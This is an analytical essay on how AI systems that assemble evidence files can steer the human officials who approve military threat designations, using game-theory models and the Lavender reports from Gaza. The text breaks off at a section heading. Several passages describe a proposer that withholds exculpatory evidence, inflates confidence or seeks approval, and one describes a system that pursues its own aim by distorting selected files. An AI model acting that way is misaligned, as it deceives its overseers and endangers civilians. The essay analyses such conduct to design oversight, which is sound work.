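# AI Control over the Evidence That Human Authorizers See When Approving Threat Designations

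## What an authorizer sees when an AI proposes a threat designation

A threat designation is an official decision to treat a person, group or site as a threat, and it permits actions such as a strike, surveillance or deportation. Usually a proposer, which is an office or increasingly an AI system, puts the designation forward, and an authorizer, a human official, makes it effective by approving it. Authorizers rarely go through the underlying record, which is everything that exists on a case. They read an evidence file, which typically holds a summary, some images and documents, perhaps a score, and a recommendation.

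Armed forces call the AI systems that prepare such files decision-support systems, because they inform a human decision and do not fire weapons themselves. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022 an American army corps used one, the Maven Smart System, to do the targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Even if a human always makes the final decision, the system that finds the target may also prepare most of what that person reads before approving it.

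### The approval chain

Suppose an army wants to know where an armed group keeps its vehicles, and an AI system proposes a repair yard on the edge of a town. The yard is invented, but the steps are modelled on a worked example in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways. In the memo's example, AI agents combine intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list with confidence levels, sourcing and an estimate of civilian harm.

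Collection begins when a drone films trucks at the yard one night. The system sends the drone back on four more nights. No sensor records the yard at noon, when the customers are farmers and the district ambulance service, so the underlying record never contains them. If an officer schedules the drones, that officer could notice the gap. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents built on large language models can take over that job, tasking further sensors, judging when they have enough evidence, and deciding whether and when to consult a human.

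The system then searches the record for the yard's coordinates, the group's name and its members' phones, and gets 400 hits. It misses the yard's business licence, which a clerk filed under another spelling of the owner's name. Someone who knew the town or ran a second search with different terms might catch the omission.

The system selects twelve of the 400 hits. It leaves out an intercepted call in which a driver complains about an ambulance's gearbox. An analyst with access to the other 388 items and an afternoon to read them could notice the omission. Another AI later in the process probably would not, since it works from the same twelve. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) describes controlled tests in which changing the mix of ordinary documents steered an agent's decisions, while changing only their order did not. Simple warnings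 did not solve the problem, though some current agents resisted sustained steering much better than others.

The authorizer next reads the summary. A patrol wrote that it saw two trucks once, "possibly the group's", but the summary has "group vehicles at the site". Only a reader who compares the summary with the original can tell that the doubt has been removed. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in news interviews and product reviews in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*. The models they tested changed the sentiment of the source in 21.86% of cases, and a person who read only the summaries could not have known which ones. In 5.94% of cases, the summary leaned towards the opening of the text. The models were small or old even then, so these rates are a poor guide to a system in use today.

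The system attaches a confidence score of 0.91. Five of the twelve items repeat a single informant's account, which the score does not show, though an engineer who knows the scoring method could discover this. The system then recommends a strike within six hours, before the trucks move. It leaves out other options, such as watching for another week or sending a patrol to look. A military lawyer reviewing the proposal might ask about them if there is time before the six hours run out.

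At the last step, approval, the colonel who must sign has a page with two images, a paragraph, the score and the recommended strike. She can notice a blurred image or two items that contradict each other, but not that the licence and the gearbox are missing or that nobody filmed at noon. The people who could have caught each loss work earlier in the process and have no say over the strike, which the colonel decides using only the material that reached her. Accounts of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, describe missing material, and accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that listed people in Gaza as targets, describe hurried approval.

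### Four ways to shape the decision

Everything in the yard example could happen without bad intent. A proposer that controls the file can still push the authorizer towards signing in four ways.

- Selective evidence: every item in the file is true, but the choice of items makes the whole misleading. The twelve items on the yard are genuine, and the ambulance call is not among them.
- Framing: the wording tilts the reader while the facts stay put. The same patch of gravel can be a "staging area" or a "truck park".
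- Stated confidence: the file expresses more certainty than the evidence supports, as when five repetitions of one informant help to produce a 0.91.
- Persuasion in dialogue: the authorizer asks questions and the system argues back. The colonel wonders whether the trucks are civilian, and the system replies that civilian trucks would not come at night.

Dialogue gives a proposer something that a fixed document cannot, because the colonel's questions reveal which doubt is holding her back.

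Experiments give mixed results on how much an AI's stated confidence influences people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants felt slightly surer of their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale). *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with AI partners and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question had more effect, raising appropriate switching by 12%. People are generally right to prefer specific evidence to a bare number, but this preference helps the AI proposing a designation when it also chooses which evidence to show. Selective evidence would therefore probably influence an authorizer more than an inflated confidence score.

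Explanations can also make people more confident without improving their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered alone, then saw an AI prediction, then an explanation of it. The explanation raised their mean confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not further improve their accuracy.

### Automation bias and the triage trap

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary information. One measure of it is how often people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time when the AI gave no explanation and 37.7% of the time when it gave one, a difference well within chance. Explanations did make them more likely to follow correct advice (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%). An authorizer who behaved like these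 participants would approve most of the bad proposals, and explanations would not help her identify them.

In automation bias, a person has contrary information but gives it too little weight. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a pattern in which AI-enabled workflows determine which options reach a commander before the commander weighs any of them. The colonel shows automation bias if she sees both "militia truck park" and "town garage" and picks the wrong one because of the 0.91 score. She is in the triage trap if the system discarded "town garage" two steps earlier, which leaves her approving a designation instead of choosing between two.

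The trap overlaps with selective evidence, since a colonel who read the gearbox call might think of the garage herself. But Talbert is right that the distinction changes the remedy. Training people to be sceptical of machines helps them with options they can see, but someone has to supply a missing option. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to require systems to present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty. The essay also proposes that the person who finds a target should not authorize the strike, that analysts should record a first judgment before they see the confidence score, and that questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it.

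Talbert concedes that all this takes time and staff, and that there is little time for it in missile defence, where seconds count. The essay relies on one training exercise and press accounts, and does not measure how often the problem it describes occurs. Also, if the proposer must supply the rival hypotheses, it controls how plausible they look, and a weak rival may reassure an authorizer more than no rival at all.

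### Three causes that look alike

Say the colonel learns afterwards that the yard was a garage. Her page could have come out the same for three quite different reasons.

The source data may have been bad. Records go out of date, and enemies plant false ones. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list poisoned training data and spoofed sensors. An AI that gathers evidence properly can still rely on such material. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) presents 5,933 pieces of credible-looking but false information, made to test AI research agents, and finds that even limited exposure can lead an agent to a false conclusion. Prompting the agents to verify evidence reduced the problem, as did having another agent check the final report claim by claim, but even the two together did not eliminate it.

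The system may also have learned to win approval, which will happen if developers reward it whenever an officer accepts a proposal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the examples of a system that plays down estimates of civilian harm when accurate ones would complicate the mission and one that favours low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Design can have the same effect without any learning, for example when a template has a box for supporting evidence but none for contrary evidence.

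The third possibility is that the system pursues an aim its operators never gave it and uses the file to further that aim. The memo groups this with approval-seeking as forms of misalignment, meaning that a system's objectives diverge from its operators' intent, but the two need different fixes. Developers can change a reward that favours approvals. If the system has its own aim, they also have to doubt whatever it reports about itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that researchers have observed the technical failures they list in experiments with frontier models, but they call it only plausible that these failures would affect military systems in operation.

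The colonel cannot tell from the file alone what caused an error in it. Someone has to compare the file with the underlying record, and the record with the facts. A file that accurately reflects a false record points to bad data, while one that omits what the record contains points to the proposer. The direction of the errors across many files then helps to identify the cause. A careless summariser errs in both directions. In the news interviews that Alessa and colleagues used, shifts from negative to neutral were at least as common as shifts from neutral to negative. A system that seeks approval should err towards whatever authorizers approve, and should stop doing so when the reward changes. A system with its own aim is the hardest to catch, since it might distort only the few files that matter to that aim and prepare the rest accurately.

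### Why so much rests on the signature

Policy on military AI relies heavily on human approval, for defensible reasons. The laws of war require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, reads this duty as calling for human judgment of the particular circumstances. A named human can also answer for a mistake. With decision-support systems, approval is also the last chance to stop an error. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a false identification by such a system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. They conclude that safeguards must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

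American policy requires less than that. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems, a gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute to the presumption that a system which only advises leaves human judgment intact. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require, among other things, records of target selection data and logic. Anyone comparing an authorizer's file with the material behind it would need those records. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had yet to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*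 (2026).

Controls earlier in the process are weak, so more depends on the authorizer's approval. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI are a memo rather than an instruction. When congressional auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with those principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

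Critics argued during 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Witnesses told Congress this in September, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, and Davidovic makes the argument most fully. In Davidovic's example, a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi, so the prosecutor charges an innocent person. We would explain the mistake by what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. Davidovic holds that an agent that chooses the data is in the officer's position, and that final sign-off is then little more than "window-dressing".

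The analogy is good, but it also shows the limit of the argument. Real prosecutors face defence lawyers, who look for alibis. Approval is empty in the example because the officer is the only source, and an authorizer with a second source would be better placed. Villar calls the legitimacy that approval confers "illusory", but also accepts that humans can still assess information for themselves when a system merely presents what it has gathered. The damage, for Villar, comes when the system turns that information into ready-made target profiles. Davidovic is less hopeful about checking, because no human can follow an agent's work in real time and any AI set to watch it would have to do some interpreting of its own.

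Three remedies try to give the authorizer a source of information other than the AI proposing the designation. An independent evidence pipeline provides material that the proposing AI neither chose nor summarised, such as the results of a separate search by another office. An adversarial second reviewer, either a person or an AI, looks for faults in the proposing AI's case. An advocate against designation makes the best case that the designation is wrong, as a defence lawyer would, whether or not the advocate believes it.

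## How true evidence can mislead a careful reader: the prosecutor model

An authorizer can read every word of a file, reason without error, know exactly how the proposer chose its cases, and still approve twice as many designations as there are threats. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with an example about a prosecutor and a judge. The example rules out the easiest remedy, which is to tell authorizers to be more careful.

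### Sixty approvals from thirty threats

In the prosecutor model, the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge wants to be right. Here the proposer is the prosecutor and the authorizer is the judge. Of 100 candidates for designation, 30 are threats and 70 are innocent, and both sides know those totals. The authorizer considers approving an innocent candidate as bad as rejecting a threat, so she approves whenever a candidate is at least 50% likely to be a threat. The proposer benefits from every approval. It may choose any rule for flagging candidates, but it has to apply the rule honestly, and the authorizer knows the rule.

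If the proposer flagged nobody, or everybody, she would still see a 30% chance for each candidate and would reject them all. If it flagged only the threats, she would approve 30. Its best rule is to flag all 30 threats and 3/7 of the innocent, which comes to another 30 people. A flagged candidate is then a threat in 30 cases out of 60, exactly 50%, and she approves all 60. She knows that half of them are innocent, but she cannot tell which half. (The model breaks ties in the proposer's favour, which hardly matters, since flagging 29 innocent people would put her just over 50%.)

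The fraction 3/7 is the largest share of innocent people that the rule can flag while she still approves the flagged candidates. With one more innocent person among them, the chance that a flagged candidate is a threat would be 30 in 61, and she would reject them all. The rule flags every threat because each one allows one innocent person to be flagged too. The 40 unflagged candidates are therefore all innocent, and she is certain of it. Her beliefs still average to the correct 30%, with 40 candidates at 0% and 60 at 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this averaging is the only limit that a reader's rationality places on what a sender can make her believe.

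The arrangement does not make the authorizer's decisions any more accurate. She decides correctly in 70 cases: the 40 she rejects and the 30 threats she approves. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had rejected everyone without opening a file.

A stricter standard helps a lot. At an approval threshold of 75%, by the same reasoning, the proposer can get at most 40 approvals, 10 of them for innocent people. At 90%, it can get at most 33, about 3 of them for innocent people. But someone else would have to impose the standard, because an authorizer who weighs the two mistakes equally has no reason of her own to reject a file when she is 60% sure the person is a threat.

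Even a weak second source of evidence helps. Suppose the authorizer gets one extra item on each candidate from an independent evidence pipeline, and the item is correct 60% of the time. Every flagged candidate starts at exactly 50%, so a single contrary item would lead the authorizer to reject the case. A proposer that expects this will flag fewer innocent people, so that each case stays at 50% or higher even after a contrary item. Its best option is then to flag 20 innocent people, for 50 approvals in all, which reduces wrongful approvals by a third.

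That gain disappears if the proposer sees the extra item first. The proposer can then flag 12 threats and 12 innocent people where the item is contrary, and 18 of each where it is not, which brings approvals back to 60. An independent pipeline therefore has to deliver its material to the authorizer and also keep it from the proposer.

The model assumes that the proposer cannot depart from its rule or hide a result it has obtained. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption for prosecutors by citing *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court required them to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. A prosecutor under *Brady* still decides whom to subpoena and which tests to order, which is all the freedom the example requires. An AI system that applies one fixed model to thousands of candidates also fits the assumption fairly well, provided authorizers learn how it behaves.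 A proposer that cannot commit itself in this way can gain no more than one that can, so 60 approvals is the most that any proposer in the example can get from a rational reader.

The proposer also has to know the base rate, the share of candidates who really are threats. If it wrongly believed that 40 of the 100 were threats, it would flag two-thirds of the innocent, and a reader who knew the true figure would reject everything. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor in roughly this position, new to the job and facing a judge who knows from experience how many defendants are guilty. A system whose developers reward it for each approval could learn how many people to flag by trial and error, flagging more until approvals collapsed and then flagging fewer, so its ignorance of the base rate would not protect an authorizer for long.

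### Eight items out of twenty

Unlike the authorizer in the prosecutor example, most people who read an evidence file don't know the proposer's rule, so selective evidence can mislead them far more.

Suppose one candidate in ten is a threat, and the underlying record on each candidate holds 20 independent items. Each item is either incriminating, meaning it points towards the person being a threat, or exculpatory, meaning it points away. An item has a 60% chance of being incriminating if the person is a threat and a 40% chance if the person is innocent, so a single item is only weak evidence. One such item might be a phone call to a member of an armed group, which is somewhat more common among members but also common among the shopkeepers who serve them.

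Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in odds. The odds start at 1 to 9. Each incriminating item multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each exculpatory item divides them by 1.5. A typical innocent person has 8 incriminating items and 12 exculpatory ones, which gives two very different answers:

- With the full record, the odds are 1/9 × 1.5⁸ ÷ 1.5¹² ≈ 0.022, a probability of about 2%.
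- With only the 8 incriminating items, taken at face value, the odds are 1/9 × 1.5⁸ ≈ 2.85, a probability of about 74%.

All eight items are true, and the reader's arithmetic is correct. Her mistake is treating eight items that somebody picked as if they were the first eight to come in.

The effect is worse across a whole population. With 1,000 such candidates, 100 of them threats, and the same 50% threshold, a reader who sees the full record needs at least 13 incriminating items out of 20 before she approves a designation. A reader who sees only the incriminating items and takes them at face value needs six, and 87% of innocent people have at least six.

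| What the authorizer reads | Threats approved (of 100) | Innocent people approved (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 42 | 19 |
| Only the incriminating items, at face value | 100 | 787 |

The full record has a drawback too, since it justifies approving fewer than half of the threats. The evidence is weak, and most threats look much like everybody else. The proposer's files miss almost no threats, but that is because they lead to the approval of 887 people out of 1,000.

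### Unravelling

Suppose the authorizer now knows that every record has 20 items and that the proposer wants approvals. If she sees 8 incriminating items, she can infer that the other 12 must be exculpatory, because a proposer that wants approval has no reason to withhold incriminating ones. Her estimate therefore returns to 2%, even though she hasn't read the missing items.

Economists call the general form of this argument unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked it out for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misstate them, and credited essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman. Suppose each file has one further document that the proposer may attach or leave out, graded from 1 (clears the candidate) to 10 (damning), with all grades equally common. If the authorizer assumes that a missing document is average, 5.5, the proposer will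 attach everything from 6 up. Missing documents then run from 1 to 5 and average 3, so the proposer does better to attach the 4s and 5s as well. That leaves 1 to 3, with an average of 2, and the process continues until only the 1s are missing. The authorizer then assumes the worst about any missing document, so the proposer gains nothing by withholding one.

The argument works only if the reader knows what the proposer wants and how much there is to disclose. Milgrom makes the second requirement explicit by assuming that the buyer can check a statement like "I have reported everything I know."

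The authorizer also needs time to read the whole record. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. In the 20-item example, suppose the authorizer has time for eight items and all eight are incriminating. Her estimate should rise only from 10% to about 16%, because 58% of innocent people also have at least eight incriminating items in their records. If she has time for twelve and all twelve are incriminating, her estimate rises to 54% and she approves. A short file should therefore count for less than a long one, even when every item in both is incriminating, and a reader has to know the size of the full record to make that correction.

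### When the authorizer does not know what the proposer searched

Milgrom mentioned but did not explore the possibility that the buyer cannot verify how many facts the salesman has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined this possibility for company managers who withhold forecasts. In one of Dye's two explanations, investors cannot be sure that a manager has any news, so they cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

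The same thing can happen with designations. Take 100 files, each 60% likely to concern a threat. In 20 of them, picked at random, the proposer has also checked the candidate's phone location data, which settles the question: 12 are threats and 8 are innocent. The proposer attaches the 12 results that help it and leaves out the other 8. The authorizer now has 88 files without phone data. She knows that the proposer hides unwelcome results, but even after she allows for that, each file is still 55% likely to concern a threat (48 of 88). She approves them all, including the 8 people the proposer has already found to be innocent.

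With these numbers, hiding works if the proposer runs the check in at most a third of cases. Above that rate, a file without phone data is suspicious enough for her to reject it.

A log of searches solves the problem even if it leaves out the results. Eight of the files would record a phone check with no result attached, and she would reject those eight. The figure for the remaining 80 would return to 60%. A log of discarded items also works for the 20-item record, because it restores the count that unravelling depends on.

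The search software would have to write the log, since a proposer that can leave out a result can also leave out a log entry. Even then, the log would cover only searches that were run. A proposer that expects the authorizer to read the log has an incentive to avoid searching where exculpatory evidence might turn up. At the repair yard, no drone flew at noon, when it would have filmed farmers there, so there was no footage to suppress.

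Medicine has a partial answer to this. As Kamenica and Gentzkow note, major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. The equivalent for designations would be a fixed list of searches to run on every candidate, such as all plausible spellings of a name and images from several times of day. A missing result for any of these searches would count against the file. Someone still has to write a good list, and a new kind of threat may require searches that are not on it.

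### When opposing parties restore the truth

Unravelling works only if the authorizer is suspicious in exactly the right way, but an opponent can partly make up for a lack of that suspicion. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between parties who can prove what they assert brings out everything relevant. It finds that competition may be unnecessary if the reader is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. If she falls short of this, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for her shortcomings when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because then one of them wants her to know the truth, whatever it is.

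In the 20-item example, the proposer presents its 8 incriminating items and an advocate against designation presents the 12 exculpatory ones. A reader who takes both at face value arrives at 2%, without needing to know how many items exist or what anyone's motives are.

The advocate needs access to the record. An advocate who can find only three of the twelve exculpatory items lowers the reader's estimate from 74% to 46%, just enough to stop the designation. With two items, the estimate falls only to 56% and the reader approves. An advocate who receives only the proposer's file has no exculpatory items and can do little except remind the reader that some may be missing.

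*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), a follow-up to the prosecutor model, generalizes this point about access. It proves that competition is guaranteed not to reduce the information a reader gets, whatever the parties want, only if each party can produce by itself as much information as all of them could together. Its counterexample has two drug companies, each able to test only its own drug. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug probably works. If both companies published tests, each would sell to 34% of customers, compared with 25% if neither did. But a company that publishes alone drops to 20% while its rival gets 40%, so neither publishes. If each could also test the other's drug, all the information could become public. Two intelligence agencies that compete for the same surveillance budget, each holding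 the only records on its own candidates, are in much the same position as these companies.

Gentzkow and Kamenica list further assumptions, some of which seem doubtful for designations. Their model assumes that information is free, that the parties move at the same time, and that neither side can drown out the other with useless messages. If the parties take turns instead, each may keep quiet for fear of what the other would reveal in reply. The assumption about useless messages is hard to rely on when a system can generate a hundred pages in a minute.

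Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that adding parties can leave the reader worse off when disclosing evidence is burdensome, because each party may disclose less if it expects others to disclose more. When concealing evidence is burdensome instead, they find that, under some conditions, more openness by one party encourages more by the other. An agency that adds an advocate should therefore make evidence easy to submit and penalize omissions.

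### Why two advocates can outperform one neutral investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason not to appoint one fair-minded investigator to look for evidence on both sides, though that might seem simpler. An employer cannot observe the effort that goes into looking for evidence, and can often tie pay only to the final decision.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that the authorizer can designate a person, clear them or leave the case open, and that an investigator can search for incriminating evidence, exculpatory evidence or both. Each search succeeds 40% of the time. The investigator earns a bonus only if the authorizer designates or clears the person, because a bonus for open cases would reward doing nothing. One search gives a 40% chance of the bonus. Doing both raises the chance only to 48%, because when both succeed the findings cancel out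 and the case stays open. Most people would not do the second search for such a small increase.

The employer could instead hire two advocates, one who earns a bonus for a designation and one who earns it for a clearance. If both search, each wins the bonus 24% of the time, and an advocate who does not search never wins it. The second search therefore adds 24 percentage points to an advocate's chance of a bonus, compared with 8 for the lone investigator. To get both searches done, the employer would have to offer the investigator a bonus three times as large as each advocate's, and would pay three times as much on average.

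This argument for advocates depends on the assumption that nobody can see how much effort an investigator makes, which is realistic for a human. The argument is much weaker for an AI investigator, because searches take little effort and developers can record every query and reward thoroughness directly. It applies again if developers reward the AI only for what the authorizer decides.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also describe a 1998 result by Shin, in which two opposed advocates always give the reader more information than she would get by observing a single source directly. However, Shin's advocates each have their own independent evidence, so the result compares two pieces of evidence with one. An agency comparing advocates with an investigator should therefore give the investigator access to the same evidence that the advocates have between them. All of these results assume that readers weigh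 evidence correctly once they have it, and experiments with an AI advocate on each side can test how far real judges do so.

### When selection helps the reader

Someone has to cut 400 search hits down to a page, and a well-intentioned assistant may help the authorizer by hiding things from her. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an AI assistant that shares the human's goals completely. They define interference as choosing an action that leaves the human with less information than another action with the same effects on the world. They prove that even a perfect assistant must sometimes interfere.

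In one example from Emmons and colleagues, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but has no way to tell her, so it removes the others from the list. She picks one of the remaining versions, and it works. If she knows how the assistant filters, the short list is more informative than the full one would have been. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant no longer has this reason to hide things if it can communicate freely, though they add that messages take time to read and that people misunderstand them.

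Human error is another reason that reading less can help. A user has to choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that she makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. Under their formula, she picks the better setting 98% of the time after reading the summary and about 87% of the time after reading the manual, because she sometimes learns from the manual that the better setting is worth only 1. Her choice is worth 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The gain is small and depends on their model of error.

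Emmons and colleagues stress that a human who knows the assistant's policy keeps calibrated beliefs, meaning that what she thinks is 70% likely happens 70% of the time. If the assistant hides information, she becomes less certain, but her beliefs stay calibrated. Calibration alone doesn't prevent wrongful approvals, since the authorizer in the prosecutor example is also perfectly calibrated and still approves threat designations for 30 innocent people. The software user is protected because the assistant's objective matches her own.

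A filter can also remove evidence whose importance only the reader would have recognized. A colonel who once served in the town, for example, might have found significance in an intercept that the system rated trivial. Emmons and colleagues built a game in which each product has two qualities, one that only the human can see and one that the assistant may be able to see. Hiding a product conveys the assistant's information about it but prevents the human from using her own. They found that the more private information the assistant has, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

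An auditor can often tell a harmless filter from a slanted one by looking at the discarded items. The short summary of the software settings omits how much better one setting is but keeps which one is better. The proposer in the 20-item example discards items according to which way they point. If it had picked 8 of the 20 at random, the chance of getting all 8 incriminating items would have been 1 in 125,970. An innocent filter can also discard more items from one side, for instance if exculpatory items tend to be duller, so a lopsided set of discards is a reason to investigate but does not prove intent.

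Researchers have recently trained systems to withhold information for the reader's benefit. The system in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much supporting information would reduce human error in each case, and shows it only when the estimate is high enough. In one task, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and the supporting information was another model's verdict. Their accuracy was 79% when they never saw the verdict, 76% when they always saw it, and 81% when the system showed it in up to 30% of cases. In a task with noisy images, the supporting information was a short list of likely labels. Accuracy was 77% without the list, 85% when it was always shown, and at best 86% when the system chose when to show it.

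Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with a total of 545 people, comparing the system's choices with those of participants who decided when to ask for help. The system did better on images (80% against 77%) and no better on emails (82% against 83%). On emails, participants followed the advice 85% of the time when they had not asked for it and 96% when they had.

The email result gives some support to Talbert's proposal that analysts record a first judgment before they see a confidence score, since the information that did harm on average was a machine's verdict. It gives weaker support for letting a proposer choose the evidence, because the system of Giacchetta and colleagues decides only whether to show a block of information, not which parts of it. The system was also trained to improve the reader's accuracy, using emails and images with known correct answers. To train such a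 filter for designations, an agency would need a large set of past cases in which someone had independently established whether the person was a threat.

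## Lavender in Gaza: approving names from a machine-made list

About two weeks into the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israeli intelligence staff checked by hand several hundred names that a computer system called Lavender had marked as militants. About 90% turned out to have links to Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the system's lists without looking into each name. If this account is right, the evidence file for each of thousands of people held little more than a name and a number. The account comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. It appeared in April 2024 in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), and the Israeli military rejects it.

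### What the officers described

Lavender rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the traits of known operatives and looked for the same traits in everybody else. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists traits that such a system could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often.

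At its peak the system listed 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the number changed all the time because it depended on the threshold the army set. On days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked at a lower threshold. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

For supposed junior militants, officers did not have to ask why the machine had chosen a name or examine the raw intelligence behind it. They did have to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name at this stage and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". An assessment of likely civilian deaths followed. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 such deaths for each junior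 operative.

### The army's account

The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), describe a very different procedure in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a statement they last updated in October 2026. They say Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups so that an analyst can find relevant material faster, and that a person's presence in it can never be the sole basis for treating them as a target. By their account, a trained analyst must identify the target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike.

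Much of the army's account can be true alongside what the officers said. An approval could take 20 seconds even if the tool never orders a strike, a human approves every name and a written rule demands an independent examination. Elliott (2024) reconciles the two accounts in a similar way in *Expedient or Reckless?*, reading the army as describing the tools' purpose and the intended process, and the officers as describing what people did with the tools in the first weeks of the war. Elliott also points out that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. The army's updated statement sets no minimum time for an examination.

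The IDF's and the officers' accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. In a reply to the Guardian in April 2024, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But three people familiar with Lavender told the Washington Post that December that it scores each person on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Both descriptions fit the ordinary meaning of prediction, so the evidence on this point favours the officers.

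It is harder to say who is right about the rules. The officers claim that the army waived the independent examination for junior militants, which would be more serious than individuals skipping it. The IDF says that its regulations never allow technology to identify a target in place of a human. Two people told the Washington Post that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one when the war began. On civilian deaths, the IDF says that it assesses every strike individually, while the officers describe a fixed allowance. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge such reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

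### What a name and a score let an authorizer test

An officer given a name and a score can see that the score is above the threshold. She can check whether the person is a man and, with a population register, whether other people share the name, but she can't see what produced the score.

Two hypothetical men both score 85, though the case against the first is far stronger. Hamas's own files name him. The second shares a WhatsApp group with a militant and has changed his phone and his address twice since the war began. According to the Washington Post, all of these things could raise a person's score.

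The second man may also have these traits simply because bombing drove him from his home. One officer told Abraham that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. If a model has learned from peacetime data that frequent changes of phone and address point to a militant, it will overrate a large part of a displaced population, and a score of 85 will look the same as it did before.

Most of the mistakes that the officers described cannot be seen in this file. Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that had once been an operative's. B. said that phones caused most of the errors, for example when an operative had given his to a son or an older brother. Checking that the target is male would not catch such an error, because the son or brother is also male. An officer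 who listens to a voice on that phone is still relying on the system's mistaken link between the phone and the name.

In the hypothetical repair yard case, the missing evidence had dropped out long before the colonel saw the file. With Lavender, an analyst could see some of the evidence behind a score by double-clicking on the prediction, according to the Washington Post. But the army had told the officers who approved names that they did not need to look, so they could miss this evidence even though it wasn't hidden. Looking would not have caught every error, though. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If a score is based on a faulty record, an analyst who opens that record will find that it supports the score.

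### A 10% error rate over 37,000 names

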